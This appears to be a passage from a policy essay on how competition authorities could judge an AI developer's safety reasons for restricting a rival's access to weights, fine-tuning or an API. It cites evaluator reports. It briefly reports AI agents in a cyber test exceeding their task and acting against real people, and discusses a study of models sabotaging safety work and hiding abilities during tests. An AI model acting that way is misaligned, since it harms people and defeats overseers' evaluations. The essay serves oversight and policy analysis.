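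Secrecy is the hardest problem. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, including staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models, so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

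The difference between the public and private versions can matter. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version that one important indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was true, but "about two" would have told readers more. Brinsa also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even with the private version, experts and the lab can disagree about whether the lab has passed a threshold it set itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

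In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their judgments. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, points out that readers otherwise can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also warns that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly. Many claims in a competition case would be narrower. For example, an engineer can determine whether a hardware login key would have stopped a particular intruder.

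Full publication won't always be possible in such a case, because evidence about a software attack can help attackers and Arden's records may contain trade secrets that Kestrel would want to see. Courts and competition authorities already partly solve this problem by letting outside lawyers and experts read material that the rival company may not see. The authority can then publish its conclusions, describe what it has withheld, and explain how much the outcome depends on it. METR did something similar in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR read an unredacted report and assessed the cuts that Anthropic had made for the public version.

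Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that some of them, as METR discloses, have close social ties to lab employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

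The objection about staff numbers is weaker in a competition case, where a few experts may need to answer only one or two questions. The objection about power is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator who depends on the lab's goodwill still has a reason to go easy on the lab. An authority could solve this by appointing the evaluator itself, using its legal powers to get the evidence, and checking for ties to both the lab and the rival.

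Government institutes don't depend on a lab's money, and Britain's AISI has already tested Mythos Preview, but they have practical limits. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was responsible, but the delay could have used up more than half of a regulator's 90-day deadline.

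Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models, acting as research assistants inside an AI lab, would sabotage safety work, and whether they could tell a test from real use. A model that hides its abilities during a test could make open access look safer than it is, so testers should try as hard as a determined attacker would to draw those abilities out.

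Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who may use which models. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody checks them. Legislators have more authority but act slowly and can set only crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body that works from published criteria. In a competition case, it would probably work best for such a body to answer narrow technical questions, such as how many test intruders got past a proposed login system, and for the competition authority to decide whether the remaining risk justifies the loss of competition. In Europe, the competition authority could also ask the AI Office, which has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Bologa suggests that competition officials use what the office learns.

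### Withheld weights

Suppose Kestrel asks Arden for a copy of the model's weights. Arden has refused such requests since before Kestrel existed and can show that refusing reduces a real danger. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. If Kestrel's copy leaked, Arden could do nothing about it.

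The comparison with partners could still count against Arden. If a cloud company stores a copy of the weights in its own data centre and runs the model for Arden's customers, Arden has accepted that another company can protect the weights. It should tell Kestrel which security standard the cloud company met, and consider letting Kestrel run the model in the same data centre without being able to download the weights.

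A 90-day limit makes no sense here, because nobody can take back published weights if a trial goes badly. A better rule is for Arden to check at fixed dates, perhaps every six months, whether an open-weight model can now do the same dangerous things. If one can, most of the safety argument no longer holds. Even then, Kestrel probably couldn't force Arden to hand over the weights, because Kestrel could use the free model instead.

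### Selective fine-tuning

Suppose next that Arden lets ten partners fine-tune the model on its servers, including a large security company that competes with Kestrel, but turns Kestrel away. Fine-tuning can weaken even a closed model's safeguards, so the danger is again real, but it doesn't explain why Arden accepts the large company but not Kestrel.

The authority should ask Arden what its partners had to do to qualify. If they submitted their training examples for screening and let Arden test the altered models, Kestrel should have the chance to do the same. If Arden chose them because each spends more than €5 million a year, it was rewarding good customers rather than addressing safety. Arden might answer that it has only enough safety staff to supervise ten companies. That could be true for a few months, but it would better justify a waiting list with a published order than a permanent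 ban on one competitor.

Here the authority can order Arden to publish its conditions, to decide on Kestrel's application within, say, four weeks, and to let an outside expert hear any appeal. It can do so without estimating the probability of a disaster or deciding that Kestrel is safe. If Kestrel's examples contain working attack code that Kestrel can't explain, Arden may refuse the application, and the authority should uphold the refusal.

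### A closed API

The closure after the break-in at the water utility is the hardest of the three to judge, because the answer changes with time. In the first week, the attack is documented, Arden has no tested alternative, and the closure plainly removes the intruder's access. An authority should not intervene at that stage, even if it finds an email from Arden's sales staff celebrating the news.

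By the ninetieth day, Arden should have tried another approach. It could give test intruders a stolen password and count how many get past hardware login keys and live monitoring, or build a version that lists flaws without providing the attack code. If it has done neither, the authority can reasonably order it to admit Kestrel on conditions similar to those in Anthropic's verification programme.

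Suppose instead that Arden ran the tests and 40 of 100 test intruders still got through. They could rebuild the attack code from the bare list of flaws, and no other public model enabled them to do so. The authority should then let Arden keep the API closed for another fixed period, however much Arden Guard earns from it. Kestrel could challenge the tests through its own expert, and the authority should review the decision as soon as a better safeguard or a comparable open model appears.
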